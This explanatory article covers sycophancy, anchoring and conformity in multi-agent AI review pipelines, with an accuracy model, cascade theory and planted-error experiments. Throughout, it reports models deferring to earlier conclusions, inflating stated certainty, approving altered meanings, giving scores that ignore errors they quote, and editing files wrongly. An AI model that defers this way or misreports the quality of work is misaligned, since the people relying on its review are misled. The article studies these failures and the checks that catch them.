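# Sycophancy and pressure to preserve earlier conclusions in multi-agent language-model review pipelines

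## What a review pipeline is and how an earlier conclusion reaches the reviewer

A review pipeline is a chain of AI models in which one model writes a text and others check, grade or rewrite it before a person sees the result. Developers build these pipelines for research reports, literature surveys, program code and question answering, expecting a second reading to catch the first model's mistakes. The review can miss those mistakes when the later model receives the earlier model's conclusion along with the work. The later model may have instructions to leave the conclusion alone, or it may accept it without being told to. Either way, a mistake in the first draft can survive into the final text, often with better phrasing.

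### Models, prompts and roles

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce a document, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on a very large body of text yields a base model, which can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer.

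The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. A later model in a pipeline can see an earlier model's work only if that work is in its context window or in files it can load there, so whoever decides what the model can see also controls what can influence its review.

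An agent is a language model with a role and some means of acting, such as searching, opening files or sending messages to other agents. The drafter writes the first version of an answer or document. The reviewer reads the draft and accepts it, rejects it or comments on it. A reviewer that outputs a score or a label is called a judge. The refiner rewrites the draft and may be the drafter, the reviewer or a third model.

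### One wrong figure, followed to the end

Suppose a health authority wants a report on a new clinic. The drafter reads a table in which the average wait for an appointment fell from 50 days to 43, a drop of 14%. It swaps the digits, writes that waits fell by 41%, and concludes that the authority should open five more clinics. The reviewer has the draft but not the table. It comments that the recommendation comes too late and that two paragraphs repeat each other. Draft and comments then go to a refiner with this invented prompt:

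> Improve the clarity and flow of the report below, using the reviewer's comments. Keep the conclusions and tone unchanged. Return only the revised text.

The refiner merges the two paragraphs and moves the recommendation to the top. The report now opens with "Waiting times fell by 41% after the clinic opened, and five more clinics should follow." Two more models have processed the report without correcting the error, which has become more prominent.

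Giving the refiner the table might not help. A drop of 14% would weaken the case for five clinics, but the prompt contains a preserve instruction, which is a direction to keep existing conclusions, results or tone unchanged while improving a text. It is unclear from the prompt whether a supporting figure counts as part of the conclusion. The prompt's last sentence makes the problem worse because it limits the refiner to returning the revised text, with nowhere to record a doubt.

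Researchers who study such failures often insert a mistake themselves, called a planted error, so that they know where it is. Recall is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything has 100% recall, so recall has to be read alongside the number of false rejections, which are rejections of correct drafts. If the correct figure is 14%, a revision that changes 41% to 14% is a repair, and the reverse change is damage. Uptake is the share of critiques that change the text they criticise, and revision inertia is a refiner's tendency to return the same answer after a critique.

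### Restricted roles in real systems

Real pipelines include roles like the invented refiner's. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that produces literature reviews. One agent drafts an outline, and others write subsections of about 1,000 words each in parallel. A reviewer agent checks outlines and sections against criteria adapted from guidelines for systematic reviews. It sends failing ones back for up to three rounds, after which the pipeline moves on even if they still fail. An editor agent improves the assembled draft's transitions, vocabulary and fluency. According to its role description, the editor "does not alter the factual content".

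The restriction is understandable, since an editor that can change facts can introduce new errors. LiRA's model has a context window of 128,000 tokens and the finished reviews average about 22,000, so the editor can read the whole draft at once and is well placed to notice when two sections contradict each other. But its role keeps it from deciding which one is right. When Go and colleagues compared versions with and without the editor, it slightly improved coverage and relevance but made the overall results slightly worse. They did not plant errors, so it is unknown how many mistakes the editor left uncorrected.

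Some roles leave an agent even less room to question an earlier conclusion. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a study of multi-agent workflows, reproduces a run in which a solver passed its answer, 11, to a verifier. The verifier passed it to a writer, which was prompted to write only the answer into a file. The answer was correct, but a wrong one that got past the verifier would have reached the file in the same way.

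Microsoft's Researcher, a commercial research agent, gives its second model more authority. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT generates the report and Claude then gives it a second pass. A post on the company's blog, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a reviewer that also produces the improved report, "without turning the reviewer into a second author". This reviewer must tie every key claim to a reliable source, which allows it to challenge facts. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Microsoft found that the two-model version outscored its single-model version by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The results do not include how often the second model overturned a conclusion.

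### Four routes for an earlier conclusion

An earlier conclusion can influence a later model through an instruction to preserve it, the visible draft, a visible score or verdict, or the stated views of other agents. A single pipeline can contain all four. The instruction is the easiest to find because a developer can read it in the prompt.

A visible draft can influence the reviewer without any instruction to agree with it. A language model computes its next token from everything in its context window, so it is more likely to write "41%" when that figure is already there. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured a simple version of this effect. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave each option. The lead is the difference,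 without that sentence, between the log probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the sentence reduces the lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 15%, a lead of ln(60/15), or about 1.39. After a sentence claiming the wrong answer is added to the prompt, the probabilities are 30% and 45%. The lead has fallen by 1.79 to −0.41, so the model's answer changes. With starting probabilities of 90% and 5%, the lead would be 2.89, and the same shift would not change the answer. A reviewer that lets a draft's claim stand may therefore be easily swayed, or may have had only a weak preference to begin with, and the final answer alone does not show which. Claims in the prompt shifted the answer probabilities of every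 base model that Yao and colleagues tested, and a claim from a professor shifted them more than one from an unreliable source. The effect may well differ in size in a pipeline, because a full draft includes arguments for its claim and a single sentence does not.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates conference peer review and gives the clearest figures on reviewers who can see an earlier verdict. An area-chair agent read a paper, its reviews and the authors' rebuttal, then wrote a recommendation. A program-chair agent received the recommendation and the same documents, then made the decision. Across eight models, the decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 episodes. When the prompt told the program chair to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, the two still matched in 891 of 939. Some of this agreement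 would have occurred without deference because both agents read the same documents, but a second stage that disagrees with the first in about 1% of cases adds very little checking.

The same experiment also tested how the stated views of other agents affect a decision. Three of the four reviews were vague and argued against the decision that the real conference had made, while one specific review argued for it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 457 of the 944 episodes, or 48%. Models sometimes reach that decision from the paper alone, so Xie and colleagues compared the results with the paper-only rate. The majority raised the rate by 17 percentage points on average, from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for GLM-5.3. Removing every numeric score from the reviews barely changed the result. Blind review means hiding the earlier verdict, score or answer from the reviewer, so removing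 the numbers is not enough if the prose still conveys the verdict.

The label on an earlier conclusion can also influence the reviewer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the claimed holder of a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) can outweigh the information in the belief itself. Introducing a draft as the work of a senior analyst puts pressure on the reviewer to agree with it, even though the label provides no new evidence.

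### How "sycophancy" came to cover agents

The term "sycophancy" entered this field as a worry about training. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old heir hiring an adult to run a company. The applicants include saints, who want to help; schemers, who have their own agendas; and sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. In this analogy, a sycophantic model pursues human approval even when the human is wrong.

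Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants on more open-ended tasks, two of which resemble reviewing a draft. In one, the assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and their comments were more favourable when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it. In the other, they analysed famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. They often repeated the false attribution, even though they could name the true poet when asked. These models were of the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so their error rates are no guide to current systems.

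In 2025, researchers extended the term "sycophancy" from agreement with users to agreement among agents. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) applied it to agents in a debate that reinforce one another's responses instead of examining them, and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) formally defined this behavior. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) also studies groups of agents, but it counts only agreement with a user's false claim as sycophancy and treats following the majority of peers as something else. A "sycophancy rate" from one paper may therefore measure what another calls conformity.

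### Different causes behind the same output

Deference is keeping or adopting a position because someone has stated it, without evidence for it. Sycophancy is deference to a user or another agent that overrides what the model would otherwise judge correct. To diagnose sycophancy in the clinic example, a developer would have to show the refiner the table without the draft and check whether it arrives at 14%. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier score, label or answer on a later judgment, even when the earlier one carries no information. Blind review is the natural remedy. Conformity is moving towards the view of other agents in a group. A developer can limit it by collecting each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

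Obedience to the prompt is a separate case. A refiner that leaves 41% in place because its prompt forbids changes to the conclusions may be doing exactly what its developers asked. The fix is to rewrite the prompt rather than train the refiner to challenge conclusions more readily.

A model may also yield because it doesn't know the answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question up to 100 times and treated it as certain when every answer was the same. They then suggested a new, wrong option. Averaged over seven models, the models switched on 10% to 29% of the questions they were certain about, depending on the subject, and on 30% to 40% of those they were uncertain about. The gap was far wider for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, at 7% and 77%. Guo and colleagues recommend changing alignment training to reduce switching when models are certain,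 and improving their knowledge to reduce it when they are uncertain. In a pipeline, access to the source table might largely substitute for better knowledge.

RLHF is often blamed for sycophancy, but it explains only part of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that every post-trained model they tested would drop a stated answer when the user objected, while base models largely did not. Base models did already defer to claims in the prompt, which is closer to the situation of a reviewer reading a draft. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same in multi-agent pipelines. Base models from four families replaced correct answers with wrong ones in the same pattern as their post-trained versions, and post-training partly reduced the problem.

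Researchers disagree about whether all this is one phenomenon or several. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) treats conformity as "scaled sycophancy", in which the group amplifies a signal that a single user also sends. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes. The answer matters most to people who train models, because a shared mechanism would let one intervention address both behaviours. A pipeline's developer can delete an instruction to preserve earlier conclusions, or hide a score, without waiting for the answer.

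## Theory: what an instruction to preserve conclusions does to accuracy

Whether removing an instruction to preserve conclusions makes the final text more accurate depends on how often the drafts were already correct, how often the reviewer and refiner fix wrong drafts, and how often they make correct drafts wrong.

### Accuracy after one review

Suppose a draft's conclusion is either right or wrong, and is right with probability *a*. The reviewer rejects wrong drafts at a rate *r*, its recall, and right drafts at a rate *f*, its false-rejection rate. The pipeline outputs accepted drafts unchanged and sends rejected drafts to the refiner, which corrects a wrong conclusion with probability *g* and makes a right one wrong with probability *h*.

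A right draft ends wrong only if the reviewer rejects it and the refiner then damages it, which has probability *fh*. A wrong draft ends right only if the reviewer rejects it and the refiner repairs it, which has probability *rg*. Final accuracy is therefore:

*A* = *a*(1 − *fh*) + (1 − *a*)*rg*

Subtracting *a* leaves the gain from review, (1 − *a*)*rg* − *afh*. The gain is positive when

*rg* / *fh* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

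The right-hand side is the odds that the draft was right. If 80% of drafts are right, review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong drafts it corrects is more than four times the share of right drafts it makes wrong. If 95% are right, it must be more than 19 times.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 drafts are right. The reviewer rejects 120 of the 200 wrong drafts (60%) and 40 of the 800 right ones (5%). Of the rejected drafts, the refiner corrects 60 of the 120 wrong ones (50%) and makes 16 of the 40 right ones wrong (40%), so accuracy rises from 80% to 84.4%. If the same two models start with drafts that are 95% right, accuracy falls to 94.6%, because there are few wrong drafts to correct and many right ones to make wrong.

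Several papers use this formula with different names for its terms. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls *rg* the correction rate and *fh* the corruption rate, while *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses "recovery" and "harm". Reitich points out that at 95% initial accuracy, no correction rate can offset a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5%. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive the same condition for yes-or-no decisions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Reports are harder to correct because a refiner can replace one wrong figure with another. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured the rates separately in a real pipeline.

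To measure these rates, a developer has to record what happened to each draft, because they can't be worked out from overall accuracy before and after a review. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems right, then 183 after trying to correct its answers. The net loss of eight could equally come from eight cases of damage and no repairs or from 17 cases of damage and nine repairs.

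The same condition applies to further rounds of review. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated self-correction on a question and finds that accuracy converges to a limit. If the rates are the same in every round, the limit in the notation above is *rg* / (*rg* + *fh*). For the reviewer and refiner in the invented example, the limit is 93.75%, so repeated review raises accuracy that starts below that level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Assuming constant rates is probably optimistic for a varied set of drafts, because mistakes that survive three rounds tend to be the ones the reviewer cannot detect.

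### With the conclusion fixed

Now add a preserve instruction and suppose that the refiner obeys it fully. It can neither repair a wrong conclusion nor damage a right one, so *g* and *h* are both zero:

*A* = *a*(1 − 0) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *a*

Accuracy no longer depends on the reviewer's recall or false-rejection rate. Even a perfect reviewer, which rejects every wrong draft and no right one, leaves accuracy where the drafter left it. In the example, the reviewer still objects correctly to 120 drafts, but all 120 go out wrong. Extra rounds add cost without changing accuracy.

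Whether the instruction lowers accuracy depends on what the refiner would have done without it. The instruction lowers accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when 80% of the drafts are right and raises it by 0.4 points when 95% are right. If the refiner follows the instruction only half the time, and equally often for right and wrong drafts, both effects halve. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models follow it.

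A developer can also instruct the reviewer to accept the conclusions as they stand. This sets *r* and *f* to zero, so final accuracy is again *a*. Worse, the reviewer's verdict then has no value.

### What an approval is worth

A verdict can be useful even when nobody is allowed to change the text. Of the 800 right drafts and 200 wrong ones, the hypothetical reviewer approves 95% of the right drafts (760) and 40% of the wrong ones (80). An approved draft is therefore right in 760 of 840 cases, or about 90%, and a rejected draft is right in 40 of 160, or 25%. A person who receives the verdicts can hold back the 160 rejected drafts. With only the polished texts, that person would have 1,000 similar-looking reports and no way to tell which 200 are wrong.

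A draft that is 80% likely to be right has odds of 4 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the approval rate for right drafts divided by the rate for wrong ones, here 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. The odds become 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. A reviewer that must approve has a rate of 100% for both, so its approval multiplies the odds by one and the chance stays at 80%, even if the model detected a mistake while reading.

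Extra approvals help only as far as each reviewer could have disagreed. With the same invented rates:

| Approvals received | Chance that the draft is right |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One or more, from reviewers that must approve | 80% |
| One, from a reviewer free to reject | 90% |
| Three, where the second and third reviewers copy the first | 90% |
| Three, where the second and third each copy half the time | 95% |
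| Three, from independent reviewers | 98% |

Reviewers are independent here if, once we know whether the draft is right, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Two copies of one model with the same blind spot are not independent, even if neither sees the other's output. A drawback of independence is that three independent reviewers will raise at least one objection to 14% of right drafts, compared with 5% for a single reviewer, and someone has to deal with the objections.

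### Information cascades

It can be reasonable for a reviewer to copy an earlier verdict. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how people who each sensibly defer to earlier choices can still reach a bad result overall. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better, and each person has one private hint of equal quality. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first. The second person infers that hint from the first choice, and her own hint cancels it, so she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after, and all 100 choose A.

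Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A person is in a cascade when their action no longer depends on their private information. For example, a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper has reason to lean towards rejection. In the simplest model, each private signal is right 75% of the time. Pooling a thousand such signals would give near certainty, but when people choose in turn and see only one another's actions, they settle on the correct choice with a probability of 81%.

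The invented reviewers fall into a cascade after two approvals. Suppose that each one reads the draft, sees the earlier verdicts, and approves if the draft is more likely right than wrong. Reviewers find a fault in 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones, so finding one divides the odds that the draft is right by 12. After one approval those odds are 9.5 to 1, and a second reviewer that finds a fault lowers them to 0.8 to 1 and rejects. After two approvals the odds are about 22.6 to 1. A third reviewer that finds a fault lowers them to 1.9 to 1, a 65% chance that the draft is right, and still approves. The third reviewer and all later ones therefore approve whether or not they find a fault, so the chance that the draft is right is about 96% after two approvals and the same after thirty.

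Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that public information can break cascades. If ten pieces of it arrive on average per thousand people, the 81% rises to 98%. In a pipeline, a source table or a failed test could serve as this public information. When the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows and adds no new information, so it can be better to put the most accurate judge late in the sequence. Banerjee's remedy is to keep the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice, as in blind review.

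An instruction to preserve conclusions is harder to overcome than a cascade. It prevents the refiner from changing the conclusion even at the first step, before any agreement has built up, and new evidence has no effect as long as the refiner follows the instruction.

The economic models assume that people weigh evidence correctly and have independent private signals. Language models may not meet either condition, and a reviewer may defer even when the odds don't justify it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, therefore uses a test that assumes nothing about reasoning, under which a cascade is present when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing agents that see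 how many earlier agents recommended an item with agents that choose alone.

### Tone, stated confidence and recorded doubt

The invented prompt for the clinic report told the refiner to keep the tone as well as the conclusions. Tone includes hedges, and a hedge is part of what a sentence claims. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests testing for a change in meaning by looking for a situation that the original sentence allows and the new one rules out. For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" allows a true value of 1.49%, but "exactly 1.5 percent" does not. By the same test, "waits fell by 41%" and "waits may have fallen by 41%" are different claims.

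An instruction to keep the tone can therefore also keep the stated confidence from changing. After the review described above, an approved draft is 90% likely to be right and a rejected one 25%, so an honest writer would express more confidence in the first than in the second. A refiner that must preserve the tone leaves both in the drafter's original wording, including any mistakes the drafter stated confidently.

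The refiner prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) separates register from confidence. It requires the refiner to match a target style and, separately, to keep the exact confidence of each claim. Keeping confidence fixed makes sense there because each original sentence is already tagged with a confidence level. When a reviewer may find new evidence, the second requirement needs an exception that lets the refiner change a claim's confidence only when the evidence changes.

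The last condition matters because models change stated confidence for no reason. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite the scientific ones as news. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For the scientific sentences, the researchers then added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty. In the news task, this cut the average rate of change from 64% to 42%, and increases and decreases became about equally common. Human annotators agreed only weakly on which of two sentences sounded more certain, so the exact rates are unreliable, but it is hard to attribute the bias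 towards greater certainty in most of the models to noise. This bias is dangerous in medicine, and *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a clinical benchmark, treats the change from hedged to certain as the most worrying distortion.

A later check may not catch the change. Kaliutau altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The judges approved the altered version 23 to 60 percentage points more often when one of the four models had first reworded the rest of the passage, although the altered sentence was the same in both versions. Most of the rewrites Kaliutau inspected contained other possible shifts in meaning, which should have made them easier to reject. One judge approved a passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation. A short checklist covering qualifications, frequency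 and certainty reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points.

Expressing doubt in prose also has risks, because later agents can treat a hedge added for politeness as evidence. In the position paper on interaction topology, later risk-manager agents denied 23% more applications when an earlier agent used the phrase "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when it described the same data neutrally.

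Recording doubts separately avoids some of this. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a queue in which people see only earlier actions with one in which they see the earlier signals. When signals are visible, a person who follows the crowd still adds their private information to the common pool, and enough contrary signals will eventually reverse the crowd's choice. They also cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range instead of only yes or no. For the same reason, a numerical confidence could carry more information down a pipeline than a bare approval.

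Without such a place, a pipeline can lose information like that held by the third reviewer in the cascade. That reviewer has found a fault, and given all the evidence available to it, the draft is 65% likely to be right. A later model that sees three approvals would put the chance at 96%. If the reviewer can output only "approve", or if the refiner must return only the revised text, the fault is not passed on. Later stages could find it again, but they have less reason to look.

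### The case for preservation

According to the accuracy formula, an instruction to preserve conclusions improves accuracy when the drafts are nearly always right and the refiner is error-prone, because it prevents more errors than it leaves uncorrected. Text that a lawyer or regulator has already approved often meets these conditions. Authority is another reason to preserve such text, but the formula doesn't account for it. If a refiner rewords an approved dosage warning, nobody has approved the new version, even if it is more accurate. The refiner should report any problem it finds and leave the text alone.

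In translation, "right" means faithful to the source. A translator who corrects a false statement in a witness's testimony has translated it badly. For this task, *a* is the chance that the text matches the source, and making a claim more accurate than the source counts as damage.

Copy-editing is closer to the clinic case, and there the evidence for restraint is strong. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments. The students had written the essays in 2021 and revised them by hand using the same comments. The models' revisions moved much further from the originals than the students' did, even when the prompt asked for only minimal edits or grammar corrections. The researchers measured this distance with sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of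 numbers and reflect some of its style as well as its meaning. Their examples show the changes in meaning more clearly. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Asked for grammar edits, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the conclusion it kept, that America is not ready.

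One way to prevent this is to limit the kinds of edit a refiner can make. In *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for cleaning training data, a small model chooses from a short list of operations, such as deleting certain lines, replacing a phrase or keeping everything, instead of rewriting the document itself. A separate program carries out the chosen operations, so each change is visible. The list limits how the refiner edits but does not specify which facts to keep.

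OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 office-editing tasks, addresses what an agent should keep when it edits files. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, distinguish under-editing, which leaves out a necessary change, from over-editing, which alters something the request did not cover. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the records imply 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in the accompanying slides and the related conclusions. An agent that corrected only the workbook would be under-editing, while one that made all the corrections but also rewrote the raw records would be over-editing.

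Agents often miss required changes and break protected content in the same task. WorkBuddy, one of the three commercial products in the study, failed 33 of the 70 medium-difficulty tasks. In 11 it only missed required changes, in eight it only broke protected content, and in 14 it did both. It changed one rule so that a 15-minute delay counted as late, but left a 15-minute delay labelled "on time" elsewhere in the document. In another file it updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hardest tasks. The automatic checks are strict, though, and rejected one medium-difficulty chart because its value was more precise than the rounded reference, so the zero pass rate probably overstates how bad the files were.

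The California task has almost the same digit swap as the clinic report, but its instructions protect the raw records and require the conclusions to follow the corrected figure. The clinic prompt protects the conclusions and does not mention the records, so a refiner that obeys it can correct 41% to 14% and still recommend five more clinics.

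## Experiments on documents that already contain an error

The accuracy formula requires measuring, in real models, how often a reviewer detects an error and how often a refiner corrects one after being told to keep the result. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) studied both in *PaperAnchor* by planting wrong numbers in research papers. They tested three sizes of Claude 5.5 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) and used only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered the correct text.

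### Wrong numbers barely change the score

In the first experiment, the models wrote 1,374 reviews of 60 papers on machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. Each paper came in five versions: the original, one with a single wrong number in the prose, one with five wrong numbers, one without those five numbers, and one without its experiments section or any tables. Most of the wrong numbers were off by two to four points. The rest of the paper still gave or implied the true value, so a careful reader could find the contradiction without any other source. Each review included a score from 0 to 100, the model's estimate of the paper's percentile among all submissions to a conference.

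| Average fall in score, compared with the original | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| The same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| No experiments section or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average gap between two reviews of the same original | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

When a paper had five wrong numbers, 91 of 98 Haiku reviews, 92 of 100 Sonnet reviews and 98 of 100 Opus reviews quoted at least one of them, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, that drop is smaller than the gap between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Some writing systems keep a revision unless its review score drops, and such a system would probably keep one that introduced five wrong numbers.

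Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers detect the errors but the score does not reflect them. The first claim is less certain, because a review counted as quoting a wrong number if the number appeared in its summary, weaknesses or questions. A review that repeated the number as an achievement of the paper therefore counted the same as one that objected to it, and the share that objected could be well below nine in ten.

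The scores also responded weakly to everything else. Removing all of a paper's evidence hardly changed Haiku's average score. Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to treat a reviewer's scores as informative only if removing the evidence lowered them by at least 10 points, and none of the three models met that standard. Earlier work had also found a mismatch between comments and scores. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on unsound papers written by an AI agent, and OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity. Among the papers that combined all the study's forms of manipulation, it gave every paper it had flagged a score high enough for acceptance.

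### Why a clean copy helps

The models did much better when they could compare two versions. In a pilot with 220 judgments, judge models saw the original next to an altered version, in both orders. They preferred the original to the version with five wrong numbers in 88% to 94% of pairs. A reviewer with a single copy has to single out a doubtful number before it looks for a contradiction elsewhere in the paper. A judge with two copies can go straight to the differences and only has to work out which value fits the tables. The judges' explanations show that they compared the versions and checked the arithmetic.

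Making a judge choose between answers may also help in itself. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it had to pick the better of two answers, it almost always did, and it was right about 66% of the time when the answers were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart.

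A pipeline has the text from before each revision, so a judge could compare it with the revised text and catch a refiner that changed 81.8% to 84.8%. This comparison would not catch the 41% in the clinic report, because the drafter made that mistake and both versions contain it. The pipeline has no clean copy of a flawed first draft to compare against.

### How many errors reviewers explain

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used a stricter measure of detection, which required a review to locate the error, explain what was wrong and quote supporting evidence. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, after checking that a reviewer could in principle detect each one. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a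 prompt that also told them to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. Both models are much older than Claude 5.5, so the stricter measure explains only part of the difference from Nguyen and Bagci's figures.

Detection depended heavily on the type of error. Working from the text alone, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Of the errors in the study, a reversed trend is among the closest to a wrong conclusion.

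The models gave high scores regardless of quality, with averages ranging from 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, even for a group of papers that human reviewers had given 3.4 on average. Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor that read each paper with its two reviews and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions exactly matched those of a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Like the program-chair agents in the peer-review simulation, the editor added almost no independent check.

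Listing the authors as members of prestigious or obscure institutions changed neither the scores nor the detection rate. The labels on a document may therefore matter less in a full review than for a single claim, although detection was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

Older models often missed errors even when asked directly to find them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created 713 test papers by planting errors that each invalidated a key claim, then asked five models to list the passages most likely to be wrong. GPT 5, the best of them, included the right passage among its first three guesses for 19.2% of the papers and among its first ten for 39.1%. Newer models would probably do better.

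Human reviewers miss many planted errors too. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and the average reviewer found about three of the nine errors.

### Recomputing each number

A program can check some claims without relying on a reviewer's judgment. Nguyen and Bagci built one, also called PaperAnchor, which recalculates the numbers in a paper from the raw data while a model is writing. It works in four steps:

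1. Before the session starts, the program takes a snapshot of the project's files.
2. When the model adds or changes a number, it attaches an invisible tag and writes a matching recipe. The recipe is a few lines of Python code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data, with a one-line description of what the value means.
3. After the edit, the program runs the recipe and compares the result with the number in the text.
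4. If the two disagree, the program sends the model both values. Its message tells the model to check that the recipe calculates what the sentence claims and, if so, to correct the number and leave the recipe alone.

To pass, a number has to meet three conditions. First, the recipe's result must round to the printed number. If the recipe gives *x* and the text gives *v* to *d* decimal places, the condition is

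|*x* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>

First, the recipe's result can differ from a number printed to one decimal place by at most 0.05, so a result of 81.8421 supports 81.8 but not 84.8. Second, the recipe must read data files that have not changed since the snapshot, and it cannot use written notes as evidence. This prevents the model from creating a file and then citing it. Third, the recipe cannot contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

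In the clinic example, a recipe that read the waiting-time table would return 14%, so the printed 41% would fail even if the reviewer had approved it.

### When the check has to run

The second experiment tested when a check of this kind removes errors. Nguyen and Bagci took drafts from eight research projects and made three versions of each, with different planted errors. The 24 papers contained 138 errors, with no more than six in any paper. Ninety-six were flattering errors, which improved a result of the paper's own method by 6% to 13%. The other 42 were neutral changes to a number's last digit.

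Sonnet then acted as the refiner. It revised each paper once in response to a review, under a prompt to raise the review score as much as it could. The researchers repeated this under seven conditions, or arms:

| Arm | Errors left per paper | Errors corrected, of 138 | Refiner's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 | 7.1 |
| Check offered as a tool | 2.96 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 73 | 16.5 |
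| Audit of the finished paper | 0.12 | 135 | 14.0 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 137 | 8.7 |
| Automatic blocking of failed edits | 0 | 138 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from recipes | 0 | 138 | 7.8 |

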